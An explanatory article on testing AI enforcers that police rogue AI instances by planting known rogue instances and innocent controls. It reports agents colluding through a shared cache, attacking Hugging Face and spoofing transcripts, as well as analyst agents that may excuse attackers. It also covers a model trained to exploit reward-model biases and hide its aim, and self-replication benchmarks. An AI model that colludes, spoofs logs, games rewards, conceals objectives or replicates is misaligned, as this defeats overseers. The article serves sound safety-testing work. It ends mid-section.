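# Testing AI enforcers against planted rogue instances

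## What are AI enforcers, and why test them on planted cases?

An AI enforcer is an AI system that detects rogue AI instances and flags, blocks, isolates or removes them. An instance is one running copy of an AI system, and a developer may run thousands of copies of the same model at once, each on its own task. A rogue instance is one that acts outside its authorisation in a way that causes or risks harm. It might use a stolen password or break out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). An instance counts as rogue regardless of motive, so one that breaks into a company's servers after misreading its instructions is as rogue as one that planned the break-in.

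An enforcer's record in ordinary use is a poor measure of how good it is, because nobody knows how many rogue instances it overlooked or how many of the instances it shut down were innocent. Testers can avoid this problem by planting cases. They present the enforcer with some instances they know are rogue and some they know are innocent, then score what it does to each.

### AIs that police other AIs

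In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that cooperative AIs should police the rest. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to adopt whichever agents perform best, and expects these will often be agents that deceive, gather power and evade their constraints. Training cannot eliminate all such agents, because a clever enough one can behave well for as long as anyone is watching.

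So Hendrycks turned to institutions, particularly what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which a group's members band together to resist domination by the strongest among them. The AI version is an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence. Many AIs with differing goals, helped by humans, would join forces to stop any single AI from seizing too much control. Rules and incentives might keep a malicious AI from arising, but Hendrycks thought a Leviathan was the best protection available against one that already exists.

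Hendrycks acknowledged several weaknesses in the proposal. A Leviathan works only while no one agent is stronger than all the others combined, and power tends to concentrate. It may also be hard to find good ways of destroying an AI that has few vulnerabilities. The worst case is collusion, in which AIs use the channels people built for them to cooperate against people. Hendrycks's answer was to keep the Leviathan dependent on humans, somewhat as coral and the algae inside it depend on each other. But he admitted that humans have little to offer advanced AIs in return and that evolutionary pressure would work against any such arrangement. A Leviathan would therefore reduce the risk from any single agent but create a new risk from the system as a whole. Hendrycks found it only plausible that this trade is a good one.

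Enforcement also assumes that the police can tell who is rogue. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) makes this assumption explicit in a formal model. AI farmers grow barley or hops, trade to make beer, and decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to use for expanding. Generous farmers expand more slowly, so selfish ones take over unless something stops them. Enforcers refuse to trade with farmers who don't share. In simulations with language-model agents, plain altruists disappeared quickly. Populations of enforcers kept humans supplied for longer and then collapsed too. The longest-lasting design shared and excluded others only while its own kind held a large majority. All of this enforcement depends on each farmer being able to read its partner's written principles before deciding whether to trade, which Chassang calls a key assumption. Outside the model, an enforcer has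 to infer whether an instance is rogue from what the instance does and writes, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

### What exists in late 2026

The systems now in use are more modest in scope than a Leviathan. Most are monitors and auditors that read other agents' logs and report what looks wrong. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described one that OpenAI built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. It reviewed coding agents' tool use and internal reasoning after their sessions had ended, and passed suspicious cases to human reviewers. By October the company had several layers of oversight, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists in order as activation probes (small detectors that read a model's internal signals), a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further stage of automated investigation, and human responders.

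Other designs would give the AI more power to act. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) propose "sentinels" that watch the messages between agents and can flag a message, clean it up or block it. A sentinel reports to a coordinator agent, which sets policy and can cut off or quarantine the sender. They use a separate watcher because each working agent sees only its own part of the conversation and so cannot spot several others acting together.

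If every message must pass through the sentinel, it can stop a bad one before delivery, but it also delays all the good ones. A sentinel that only listens in still sees every message and causes no delay, but the other agents will have read a bad message by the time it raises an alarm. In the prototype that Gosmar and Dahl tested, a mid-sized language model running on a laptop needed about nine seconds per message, which is fast enough for listening in but far too slow for blocking live traffic.

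### The investigators who could not trust their analysts

An incident in July 2026 made the reliability of AI overseers a practical problem. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software cache. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their exercises worked. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days. Two were staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

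METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about how its three investigators handled more text than they could read. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which Semafor estimated to be as long as roughly 10,000 novels. They gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and got back well over a thousand pages of analysis.

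Some of the analysis was wrong. One analyst agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another made up differences between two datasets. The bias was harder to deal with. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, under an innocuous description. The analyst agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators put a second analyst agent on the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from the other attackers on the message board.

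GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR noticed no case of an analyst lying but was not confident that it would have detected one. Spot checks were of limited help because transcript snippets made little sense without a lot of surrounding context. METR believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human had enough time.

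In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) think this predicament will become widespread. Having models oversee models seems inescapable to them because so many agents leave so many logs. They also ask whether a model can fairly audit another from the same company. METR's analysts only wrote reports, which people could dispute. An enforcer that could quarantine or delete would act directly on the same errors.

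### Catches, misses and wrongful actions

To measure such errors, testers put planted instances in the enforcer's path, and they know before the enforcer acts whether each one is rogue or innocent. This knowledge is called the ground truth. An innocent control is a planted instance that does nothing wrong, which testers include to see whether the enforcer attacks innocent instances.

A decoy, or honeypot, is a different kind of plant. It is a fake resource or target with no legitimate use, such as a file of invented passwords, so any contact with it is evidence of wrongdoing. Decoys can expose rogue instances that nobody planted, but they can't show whether an instance that leaves them alone is innocent or just careful.

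Each planted instance is either rogue or benign, and the enforcer either flags it or doesn't, which gives four outcomes. The counts in the table come from a prototype test by Gosmar and Dahl, who planted 500 attacks and 500 benign messages for a sentinel using the language model Gemma 4 to screen. A fuller test would plant whole running instances instead of messages, but would count the outcomes the same way.

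| Ground truth | Enforcer acts | Enforcer does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | Catch (419) | Miss (81) |
| Innocent | Wrongful action (57) | Rightly left alone (443) |

The catch rate is the share of planted rogues that the enforcer acts against, here 419 out of 500, or 84%. The wrongful-action rate is the share of innocents that it acts against, here 57 out of 500, or 11%. Both rates depend on the cases being labelled correctly. Gosmar and Dahl had a language model write each message to be either an attack or benign, and two people who labelled a sample of 100 without seeing the intended answers agreed with at least 98 of them. The test covered single messages and short conversations, but not collusion between agents, a threat that Gosmar and Dahl give as a main reason for having sentinels.

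### Why a field record misleads

Without labels, someone running the same sentinel on the same thousand messages would see only 476 alarms and 524 messages let through. They could not tell the 57 wrongful actions from the correct alarms, or the 81 misses from the messages that were rightly let through. Field data come without labels too. As Tarre reported, OpenAI could not yet measure with confidence how often its monitor missed misbehaviour in real traffic. Comparing the monitor's flags with cases that employees report on their own is of limited use, because people tend to report what is easy to see.

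The record is also unreliable because the enforcer often writes down its own reasons for acting, and once it has deleted an instance, that account may be most of what remains. The rogues may write part of the record too. In the Hugging Face affair, agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found such spoofing in over 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a thorough forgery might be undetectable.

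Even an accurate and complete record of catches could rank a bad enforcer above a good one, because the number of catches depends on how many rogues there are to catch, and that depends on how well the enforcer has been doing.

Suppose 100 rogue instances copy themselves, doubling their number each round, and the enforcer then removes a fixed share. Suppose first that it removes 90%. In round one, the 100 become 200, the enforcer removes 180, and 20 survive. In round two, the 20 become 40, it removes 36, and 4 survive. In round three, the 4 become 8, and it removes about 7. Each round's catch is a fifth of the one before, so the total approaches 180 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 225 as the rounds continue. After three rounds, less than one rogue is left on average, and the outbreak is over.

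An enforcer that removes only 40% starts from the same 200 rogues, removes 80 and leaves 120. Those 120 become 240, of which it removes 96 and leaves 144. The population grows by a fifth each round, and so does the catch. Over ten rounds the catches add up to 80 × (1.2¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.2, which is about 2,077, and about 619 rogues are still running at the end. The enforcer that failed catches more than nine times as many rogues as the one that succeeded. Its running total is higher from round three, when it has 291 catches against 223.

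An enforcer that removes a share *r* multiplies the rogue population by 2 × (1 − *r*) each round, so the population shrinks only if *r* is above one half. At exactly one half, the enforcer would log 100 catches every round, which looks respectable, but the rogue population would never shrink.

The trend in catches, unlike the total, could reveal the enforcer's removal rate, but only to a reader who knew how fast the rogues multiply, which is unknown in the field. Catches that rise by 20% a round are a bad sign, and if the rogues double each round, the enforcer must be removing 40% of them. But about 44 rogues that triple each round, facing a much better enforcer that removes 60%, would produce the same log: 80 catches, then 96, then 115, and so on. A falling trend is also ambiguous, because catches drop both when the enforcer is winning and when the rogues have learned to hide from it.

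Planting supplies the missing number, a known denominator. Put 100 planted rogues before each of the two enforcers, and if they treat these as they treat the others, the first acts against about 90 and the second against about 40, whether the wild population is booming or nearly extinct. The innocent controls need a known total for the same reason. An enforcer that removed everything in sight would catch every planted rogue, and only the controls would expose it. (How many catches are worth one wrongful action is a separate question, and the answer depends on what each mistake costs.)

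The method would have suited the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators could have mixed in some transcripts that people had already read closely, a few malicious and a few dull, and counted how often the analyst agents excused the malicious ones or accused the dull ones. That would have given them an error rate instead of just a suspicion. The rate would apply to the other transcripts, however, only if the analysts could not tell which ones were planted. Hendrycks compared AIs that behave well under test to Volkswagen's cars, which ran clean in the emissions laboratory but polluted on the road. An enforcer colluding with the rogues would likewise have a strong reason to judge honestly only when it thought it was being tested.

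## What have planted tests of human and software defenders shown?

Testers planted known cases to check human guards and security software long before anyone proposed AI enforcers. Companies pay people to try to break into their networks, inspectors carry fake bombs through airports, and undercover police hand officers "lost" wallets to see whether they turn in the cash. Some of these tests found that defenders missed nearly everything. Others were badly designed, and their mistakes are also useful to know.

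### Penetration tests and red teams

In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to attack it. The two sides agree in writing beforehand which systems and buildings the testers may attack, what methods they may use, and when they must stop. A few people inside the organisation know about the test, so they can tell it apart from a real attack and call it off.

Choosing those few people is harder than it sounds. In September 2019, two employees of the security firm Coalfire broke into a county courthouse in Adel, Iowa, at night. The state's court administration had hired them, but nobody had told the county sheriff. The alarm worked, deputies came, and the sheriff had both men arrested despite their letter of authorisation. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. An AI enforcer that can call in outsiders, for example by asking a cloud provider to freeze an account, could cause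 the same trouble, so somebody at the provider would need to know about the test.

A penetration test in the narrow sense looks for holes in a system. It matters little whether the security staff know about the test, because an unpatched server is equally open either way. A red-team exercise also tests the people who watch the system, so they must not know it is coming. The attackers pursue a goal, such as copying a particular database, and the organisers record whether the staff notice and what they do.

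The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees passenger screening at American airports, uses both approaches. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that one TSA office tests the whole checkpoint, including the scanners and the written procedures, while another tests only whether officers follow the procedures. If an officer follows every step correctly and a bomb gets through because the scanner cannot show it, only the system has failed.

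The same gap can occur with an AI enforcer. Suppose it flags 80% of rogues when testers give it transcripts directly. In live use, perhaps only 90% of violations leave a trace in the logs it receives, and its attempts to block an instance work 95% of the time. The system then stops about 68% of rogues (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95). To measure that figure, testers have to run planted instances in the live system and count how many are stopped.

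Red teams are better at finding weaknesses than at measuring how often a defender fails. GAO's 2016 report *Aviation Security* notes that two airports might undergo the same number of red-team tests but of entirely different types, which makes their results hard to compare. Testing an AI enforcer probably requires both inventive attackers to discover what it misses and a fixed set of cases to measure its miss rate.

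### Fake bombs at the checkpoint

The best-known planted test of human defenders became public in June 2015 through a leak to ABC News. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) got mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One investigator set off a metal detector, but the screeners who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The figures came from officials briefed on the results, and government officials then confirmed them, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015).

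The official record contains few details. The public summary, DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of the Transpiration [sic] Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), withholds the number of tests, the names of the airports and the results. In *TSA* (2015), the inspector general, John Roth, gave a House committee a few more details. He said the tests took place at eight airports of different sizes, not the "dozens" reported in the press, and that the results were consistent at every one.

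Roth also said that the testers were auditors without any special knowledge or training. A former head of TSA, by contrast, had described the agency's own red-team members as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Losing to the auditors is harder to excuse than losing to such experts, because it suggests that a moderately determined amateur could have got through.

Seventy tests are enough to show that the screeners' catch rate was very low. They caught three of 70 items, or 4%, and if the tests were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 12%. If screeners had really been catching one item in five, a result this bad would have occurred in about one of every 6,000 such rounds. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Roth told Congress that TSA's internal tests had produced similar results.

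The sample is much less useful for finer questions. Spread evenly, it gives about nine tests per airport, and an airport that failed all nine could still have a true catch rate as high as a third, so the figures could not have ranked the airports. The figures also omit which items the auditors carried and how they hid them, so outsiders can't tell whether a different weapon would have been caught more or less often.

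Secrecy also makes progress hard to judge. After the next round, in 2017, ABC News reported that screeners had failed more than half the time, and one source said 80% was "in the ballpark". The official summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), again gave no results. If the 2017 round also had 70 tests, an 80% failure rate would mean 56 failures, down from 67. Luck would not easily explain that drop, but easier test items would explain it just as well as better screening. If a developer publishes only an enforcer's catch rate, outsiders will likewise be unable to tell whether a higher rate reflects a better enforcer or easier tests.

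TSA's own testing improved after 2016, when it emerged that some earlier scores were too high, partly because screeners could recognise the testers. GAO found that the office testing the whole checkpoint had hired statisticians and begun choosing airports at random. The office ran 280 tests of a single scenario, explosive devices in carry-on bags at larger airports. At a catch rate of 50%, 280 independent tests give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 12 for 70 tests. The office also set its rules for discarding results in advance, so that nobody could later discard results because they were unfavourable. It told an airport's security director about a test just before it began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because word would spread.

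Running more tests does not make up for choosing the wrong scenarios. The office that tested only the officers had results from about 12,000 tests in fiscal year 2017, based on 30 scenarios. TSA's risk assessment listed 20 kinds of attack through the fast lanes for pre-approved travellers, but only one of the 30 scenarios involved such a lane. Staff had chosen the scenarios mainly by professional judgement. People testing an AI enforcer could make the same mistake by planting hundreds of variations on a stolen password and nothing that resembles collusion.

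A test is wasted if nobody acts on the results, and *How Not to Red Team* (2016), a Council on Foreign Relations post by the security analyst Micah Zenko, argues that ignoring them can be far worse than not testing at all. By September 2018, TSA's checkpoint testers had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new agency-wide process for fixing them, which had formally resolved none. DHS later restricted a key finding from another round of covert tests to 13 named people. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that TSA's own leaders were not among them, and that the agency had not responded to the final report of November 2025 nearly five months after it was issued. The people who can repair an enforcer need to know what it missed, even though testers have good reason to hide the plants from the enforcer itself.

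One airport programme resembles what testers could do with an AI monitor more closely than these covert tests do. TSA's *Covert Testing* describes software that draws on a library of tens of thousands of images of bombs and bomb parts, and inserts them at any hour into the X-rays of real carry-on bags. Officers have to spot them during ordinary work. GAO reported that officers who fall below a monthly target must retrain, and that TSA may replace images that nearly everyone catches with harder ones.

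Testers could mix planted transcripts into an AI monitor's daily traffic in much the same way. This would let them track its catch rate over time instead of measuring it once. But if they keep replacing the easy cases, the rate will fall even if the monitor hasn't changed, so they should keep some cases fixed for comparison. They also need to make sure the results are submitted. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports submitted no data from the image programme.

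### Mystery shoppers and paired testers

A screener who searched everybody thoroughly would do very well on all of these tests but would cause very long queues. TSA did use mystery shopping, in which a tester poses as a customer and reports on the service, to check how officers treated ordinary passengers. GAO describes about 640 covert evaluations a year in which assessors used checklists to score officers' appearance, their dealings with the public and whether they followed procedure. Scores generally stayed above 80% from 2009 to 2014. The programme could detect rude officers, but it did not measure how often officers stopped innocent people for no good reason.

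A lone mystery shopper also cannot tell whether someone else would have been treated better. Paired testing solves this by sending two people who differ, as nearly as possible, in only one trait. The US housing department ran 8,047 such tests in 28 metropolitan areas for *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*. Each test paired a white tester with a black, Hispanic or Asian one. According to Black America Web's *Housing Discrimination* (2013), the two matched in age and gender and presented themselves as equally good prospective tenants or buyers. They separately approached the same housing provider about an advertised home, and the researchers compared what each was told about and shown.

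Minority testers were generally as likely as their white partners to get an appointment and to hear of at least one available home, so a yes-or-no score would have made the providers look fair. But minority testers heard of and saw fewer homes in total. Black testers learned of about 11% fewer rental units than their white partners and about 17% fewer homes for sale. A black tester working alone would have received a list of homes and had no reason to suspect unequal treatment. *HUD Study Finds that Minorities Still Face Unequal Treatment from Housing Providers*, from NLIHC, a coalition that campaigns for affordable housing, notes that real victims also cannot know what an agent told somebody else.

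HUD calls the study's figures a lower-bound estimate of discrimination. The testers were well qualified and asked about advertised homes, so the study could not measure how agents treat people with weaker finances or who hears about unadvertised homes.

For an AI enforcer, a matched pair is a rogue instance and an innocent control that have the same task and differ only in the violation. If the enforcer acts against both, it is probably reacting to the task rather than the violation, even if its catch rate is excellent. For example, it might act against any instance whose task involves passwords.

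Testers can also copy the housing study more directly by planting two rogues that differ only in a detail that should not matter. Hall and Thompson asked whether a model can fairly audit another from the same company. To test this, testers could show an enforcer 100 malicious transcripts twice, once labelled as the work of its own model family and once as a competitor's. Suppose it flags both versions of 66 transcripts, only the competitor's version of 24, only its own family's version of 4, and neither version of 6. It has then caught 90 of the transcripts labelled as a competitor's and 70 of those labelled as its own family's, a gap that the 80% average does not show.

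The evidence of bias is in the 28 split cases. With an even-handed enforcer, these would divide roughly equally, like coin tosses, and a split of 24 to 4 or more lopsided in either direction would occur less than once in 5,000 tries. AI testers also have an advantage over HUD because two transcripts can be identical except for the label, while two human testers always differ in more than race.

### Fault injection

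Engineers run planted tests on machines through fault injection. They decide how a system should respond to a known fault, cause that fault on purpose, and see whether the system responds that way. Hardware testers, for example, flip bits in a computer's memory to check that its error-correcting circuits repair them.

A standard planted test for antivirus software is the EICAR test file, a harmless 68-character string that vendors have agreed their scanners will flag as if it were a virus. The file can show that a scanner is switched on and its alarm works, but not how well the scanner would detect real malware, because every vendor knows the string. AI monitors could be tested with a similar harmless message that each must flag, to check that alarms reach a human.

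Netflix injected faults into its live service. Its Chaos Monkey shut down randomly chosen servers during office hours, when engineers were around to fix whatever broke. Viewers were not supposed to notice. A later Netflix system, ChAP, limited the damage more tightly. It exposed a small share of users to the fault, compared them with a control group of the same size, and stopped the experiment automatically if the exposed users had noticeably more trouble watching. A live test of an AI enforcer could borrow this design. Testers would give the enforcer power over a small share of the instances, measure how much legitimate work its actions destroyed compared with a control group, and cut off its power if the losses reached a preset limit.

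Testers can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this method, called error seeding, for software bugs in the early 1970s. Suppose a programmer plants *S* bugs, and reviewers who don't know where they are find *s* of them along with *n* real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found the same share of each, and the program originally held about *n* × *S* ÷ *s* real bugs.

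The same formula applies to rogues. If an enforcer catches 80 of 100 planted rogues and 12 confirmed real ones over the same period, the estimate is 12 × 100 ÷ 80, or 15 real rogues, three of which it missed. This estimate is accurate only if planted and real rogues are equally hard to catch. If the enforcer catches 80% of the planted rogues but only 40% of the real ones, there were 30 real rogues and it missed 18. Seeded bugs have often been simpler than real ones, and planted rogues may well be too, in which case the formula will make an enforcer look better than it is.

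### Police integrity tests

All these tests assume that the defender is trying to do its job, an assumption that police integrity tests don't make. New York City's Commission to Combat Police Corruption, which reviews the police department's efforts against corruption, defines an integrity test as an artificial setting that imitates situations officers meet on duty and tests whether they follow the law and the department's guidelines. An undercover officer might hand in a wallet full of cash as lost property, or investigators might leave drug money in a flat and send officers to search it. Only the investigators and the undercover staff know that it is a test. They score what the officer does with the money, not how well the officer catches criminals.

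In a wallet test in New York in the early 1970s, about 30% of the officers kept the money. When the television programme *PrimeTime* repeated the test in New York and Los Angeles in 2001, officers returned all 40 wallets intact. That is a big improvement, but a force in which about 7% of officers were dishonest could plausibly produce the same result. Small samples are better at revealing a serious problem, as the 70 airport tests did, than at showing that there is no problem.

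The results also depend on how testers choose their subjects. Some departments test officers at random, and others concentrate on those already under suspicion. A high failure rate among suspects may show that the investigators picked the right people, but it can't be generalized to the rest of the force. The strength of the temptation also affects the results. An undercover officer who pleads with someone for an hour to take a bribe learns little about what that person does on an ordinary shift, and American courts may treat such pressure as entrapment.

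An AI enforcer can also be tempted to misbehave, and its integrity may be the least tested thing about it so far. A tester could leave working administrator credentials in a transcript and see whether the enforcer reports or uses them. A tester could also plant a rogue that offers to keep quiet about one of the enforcer's mistakes if the enforcer leaves it alone. Catch rates will not reveal this sort of misconduct, since an enforcer could remove every planted rogue and still use the credentials.

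### How the precedents compare

Red teams and airport inspectors mostly count misses. Mystery shoppers and paired testers do the reverse, scoring how people treat customers who have done nothing wrong. Live fault injection records harm to bystanders mainly in order to limit it, and integrity tests record it when the undercover officer plays a member of the public. (Antivirus laboratories are unusual in routinely scoring both misses and false alarms.)

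| Precedent | What testers plant | Who knows | What they score | Is harm to innocents scored? | Use for AI enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration tests and red teams | An attack within an agreed scope | A few people in the organisation | Holes found, and whether staff respond | Rarely | Test the whole system as well as the enforcer |
| Airport covert tests | Fake bombs and weapons | The testers, and the airport's security director just beforehand | Share of items caught | No; separate checks covered conduct towards passengers | Choose plants to match known threats, and mix them into real traffic |
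| Mystery shoppers and paired testers | Ordinary customers, alone or in pairs | The testers and their employers | Quality and equality of treatment | Yes, this is the main purpose | Change one trait at a time to expose bias |
| Fault injection | A known fault | The engineers running the test | Whether the system responds as predicted | Yes in some live tests, as lost service | Set a damage limit and stop when the test reaches it |
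| Police integrity tests | A temptation | Internal investigators and undercover staff | The officer's own misconduct | Sometimes, when an undercover officer plays the victim | Give the enforcer chances to abuse its powers |

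## How are rogue instances and innocent controls built for a test?

The most realistic planted rogue for testing an AI enforcer is itself an AI system, so it may not do what the testers built it to do. Simpler plants behave predictably but are less realistic, so testers usually have to give up some realism for predictability, or the reverse.

### Decoys and scripted attackers

The easiest plant to build is a decoy, such as a file of invented passwords, which takes minutes to make. It gives good evidence only if innocent instances have no reason to open it. An agent told to search a whole server for outdated settings will open the password file along with everything else. Testers get firmer evidence by counting only attempts to log in with the invented passwords, which hardly any honest task would require. A decoy can also look fake because it may have no history, whereas people open and update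 a real password file over the years.

Testers need a planted rogue that will misbehave when given the chance. One option is a scripted attacker, an ordinary program that carries out a fixed list of steps, such as logging in with a stolen password, copying a file and erasing the log entry. Testers know it is rogue because they wrote every step, and they can run it repeatedly with the same result. They can also make its innocent control easily, by removing the forbidden steps.

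A scripted rogue instance doesn't react to the enforcer. If its access is cut off, the script won't look for another way in or invent an excuse. It also produces none of the reasoning that AI monitors rely on. Scripts are good for checking that alarms work and timing how quickly an enforcer responds, but an enforcer that stops every script may still lose to an opponent that adapts.

### Models told to misbehave

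A more flexible rogue is an ordinary language model with instructions to break the rules. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms*, Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025) built four small teams of AI agents, one each for planning trips, writing financial articles, writing code and debating questions. They then replaced one agent in a team with an adversary instructed to keep playing its normal role while manipulating its teammates into a particular harmful act. In the travel team, for example, it might persuade the messaging agent to ask somebody for credit card details.

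A rogue instance is easy to plant because testers only have to write a prompt. Nöther and colleagues simplified the work further by giving the agents imitation tools, which also meant that nobody received a real phishing message. They had two language models generate harmful acts until each had failed 30 times in a row to produce a new one, then checked and edited the results by hand. That left 188 distinct acts. They also made a longer list of 632 by allowing near-duplicates, but warned that it was no more diverse, so a test with 632 plants may cover no more kinds of harmful act than one with 188.

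The testers know which agent is the adversary because they put it there, but its teammates are harder to label. In tests by Nöther and colleagues, all the models regularly went along with the adversary, so an agent that sends a phishing message may have been duped. If motive doesn't matter, the duped agent is rogue too. But an enforcer that removes only the instigator may have made a better choice than one that removes only the duped agent and leaves the instigator in place. Testers need to decide how to score such cases before they run the test.

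Testers also need a reliable way to tell whether the harmful act took place. Nöther and colleagues tried using an AI judge, but it often marked successful attacks as failures when their wording differed slightly from what it expected. For example, it might reject a message that asked for "payment information" instead of credit card details. They found that searching the agents' messages and tool use for critical keywords was more robust.

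The main weakness of an instructed rogue as a test case is that its reasoning can reveal that it is following instructions. For example, it may remark that the main task is finished and it can now start on the side task, which a natural rogue would be unlikely to say about a theft. Testers can delete the instruction from the transcript before the enforcer sees it, but any such remarks remain in the reasoning. An enforcer could score well by noticing them and then miss rogues that nobody had instructed.

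### A model trained to hide its objective

Testers can avoid that giveaway by training the misbehaviour into the model, so that no order appears in its prompt. In an early example from March 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is now several generations old.

Marks and colleagues started from a common way of training chatbots. A second model, called a reward model, imitates human judges by scoring the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model gives some bad answers high scores, the chatbot could learn to exploit this. Marks and colleagues set out to build a model whose general aim was to give whatever answers reward models seemed to score highly, even when those answers left the user worse off.

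The researchers first invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, whatever the dish. They generated many fake blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that described these biases as real, and trained Claude on these documents. This taught the model about the biases but did not make it act on them. A further round of training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the 52 biases, and it began adding chocolate to recipes for dishes such as omelettes.

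At this stage, the model would readily admit that it was aiming for a high score, so an auditor could have found the objective just by asking. The researchers therefore also trained the model never to give its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Marks and colleagues still had to show that the model had acquired an objective and not just 47 odd habits. For this, they had held back five biases that the model had read about but had never received a reward for exploiting. It exploited them anyway, along with new biases that the researchers described to it only during testing. The behaviours had nothing in common except the model's belief that they scored well, so the researchers concluded that it was pursuing the score. This is stronger evidence than testers have for an instructed rogue, where they know the order they gave but not how the model will carry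 it out.

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. After open-ended exploration, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access, failed. The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts.

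Marks and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into this result. Even if all four teams had worked under the same conditions, three successes in four would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The winning teams also had help that a real case might not offer, because a small set of documents in the training data explained the whole fault. The researchers later found that an ordinary search for text about badly behaved AI turned up those documents just as well as the autoencoder had. Training the fault into the model removed the need for a telltale order in the prompt, but it left other traces. Given an empty prompt, the model started writing about the biases in 2.4% of its outputs. Marks and colleagues attributed this to the way they had trained it and thought the rate would be close to zero if the documents had been part of its original training.

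The game also had no innocent control. All four teams received the same faulty model and knew something was wrong with it, so the game didn't measure how often they would have accused an innocent one. The researchers already had something close to a good control, the version that had been trained on the fake documents but not yet trained to exploit the biases. An auditor who accused both versions would be detecting the effects of the documents rather than the objective.

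Training a model to go rogue costs far more than prompting one to do so. It also gives testers a different kind of certainty, because they know what the model tends to do, while an enforcer has to judge what one copy has done. A copy that has only corrected someone's spelling is not yet a rogue instance, even if it was trained to go rogue.

### Replicators

The most elaborate planted rogue is a red-team replicator, a contained test agent that acts as a rogue AI making copies of itself. Testers also need a network for it to spread through, and they have to keep count of the copies. They can then find out whether an enforcer removes copies faster than new ones appear, which they can't learn from a single planted rogue.

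How convincingly an AI can play this part depends on its abilities. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced in 2025, covers four of them: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping that copy running. Tasks include buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI ran the tasks in a sandbox and simulated outside services where it could.

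According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. The leading models were best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running.

RepliBench tests the parts of replication separately. The UK AI Security Institute said that a model that can't do the parts probably can't replicate, but one that can do every part might still fail at the whole. If a model has a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, a tester who started 100 such replicators would get about 13 that copied themselves. Many of the others might still be rogue, since an agent that uses false documents to pass an identity check has broken the rules even if it never makes a copy.

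In 2026, researchers began testing the whole sequence. Euronews (2026) reported that models in a study by Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, had broken into computers, copied themselves and used the copies to attack more machines. The researchers had planted security flaws in the target computers.

Security experts doubted that this was an immediate threat. One told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that replicating a large language model is not like copying a small worm. The weights can run to hundreds of gigabytes, and moving them around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Model size also complicates testing, because an enforcer might catch a replicator based on a very large model just by watching for huge file transfers, and then miss a smaller one.

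Smaller rogue instances may be coming. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied models that might spread through cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. One model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the full sequence in simplified tests. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) noted that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps from these tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

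All these studies measured what the attackers could do, not how well anything could stop them. They also helped the attackers by simulating services, planting flaws or leaving out security steps. If testers give a replicator the same help in an enforcer test, they should make sure the enforcer can't succeed just by guarding the one weakness they introduced.

### When the labels are wrong

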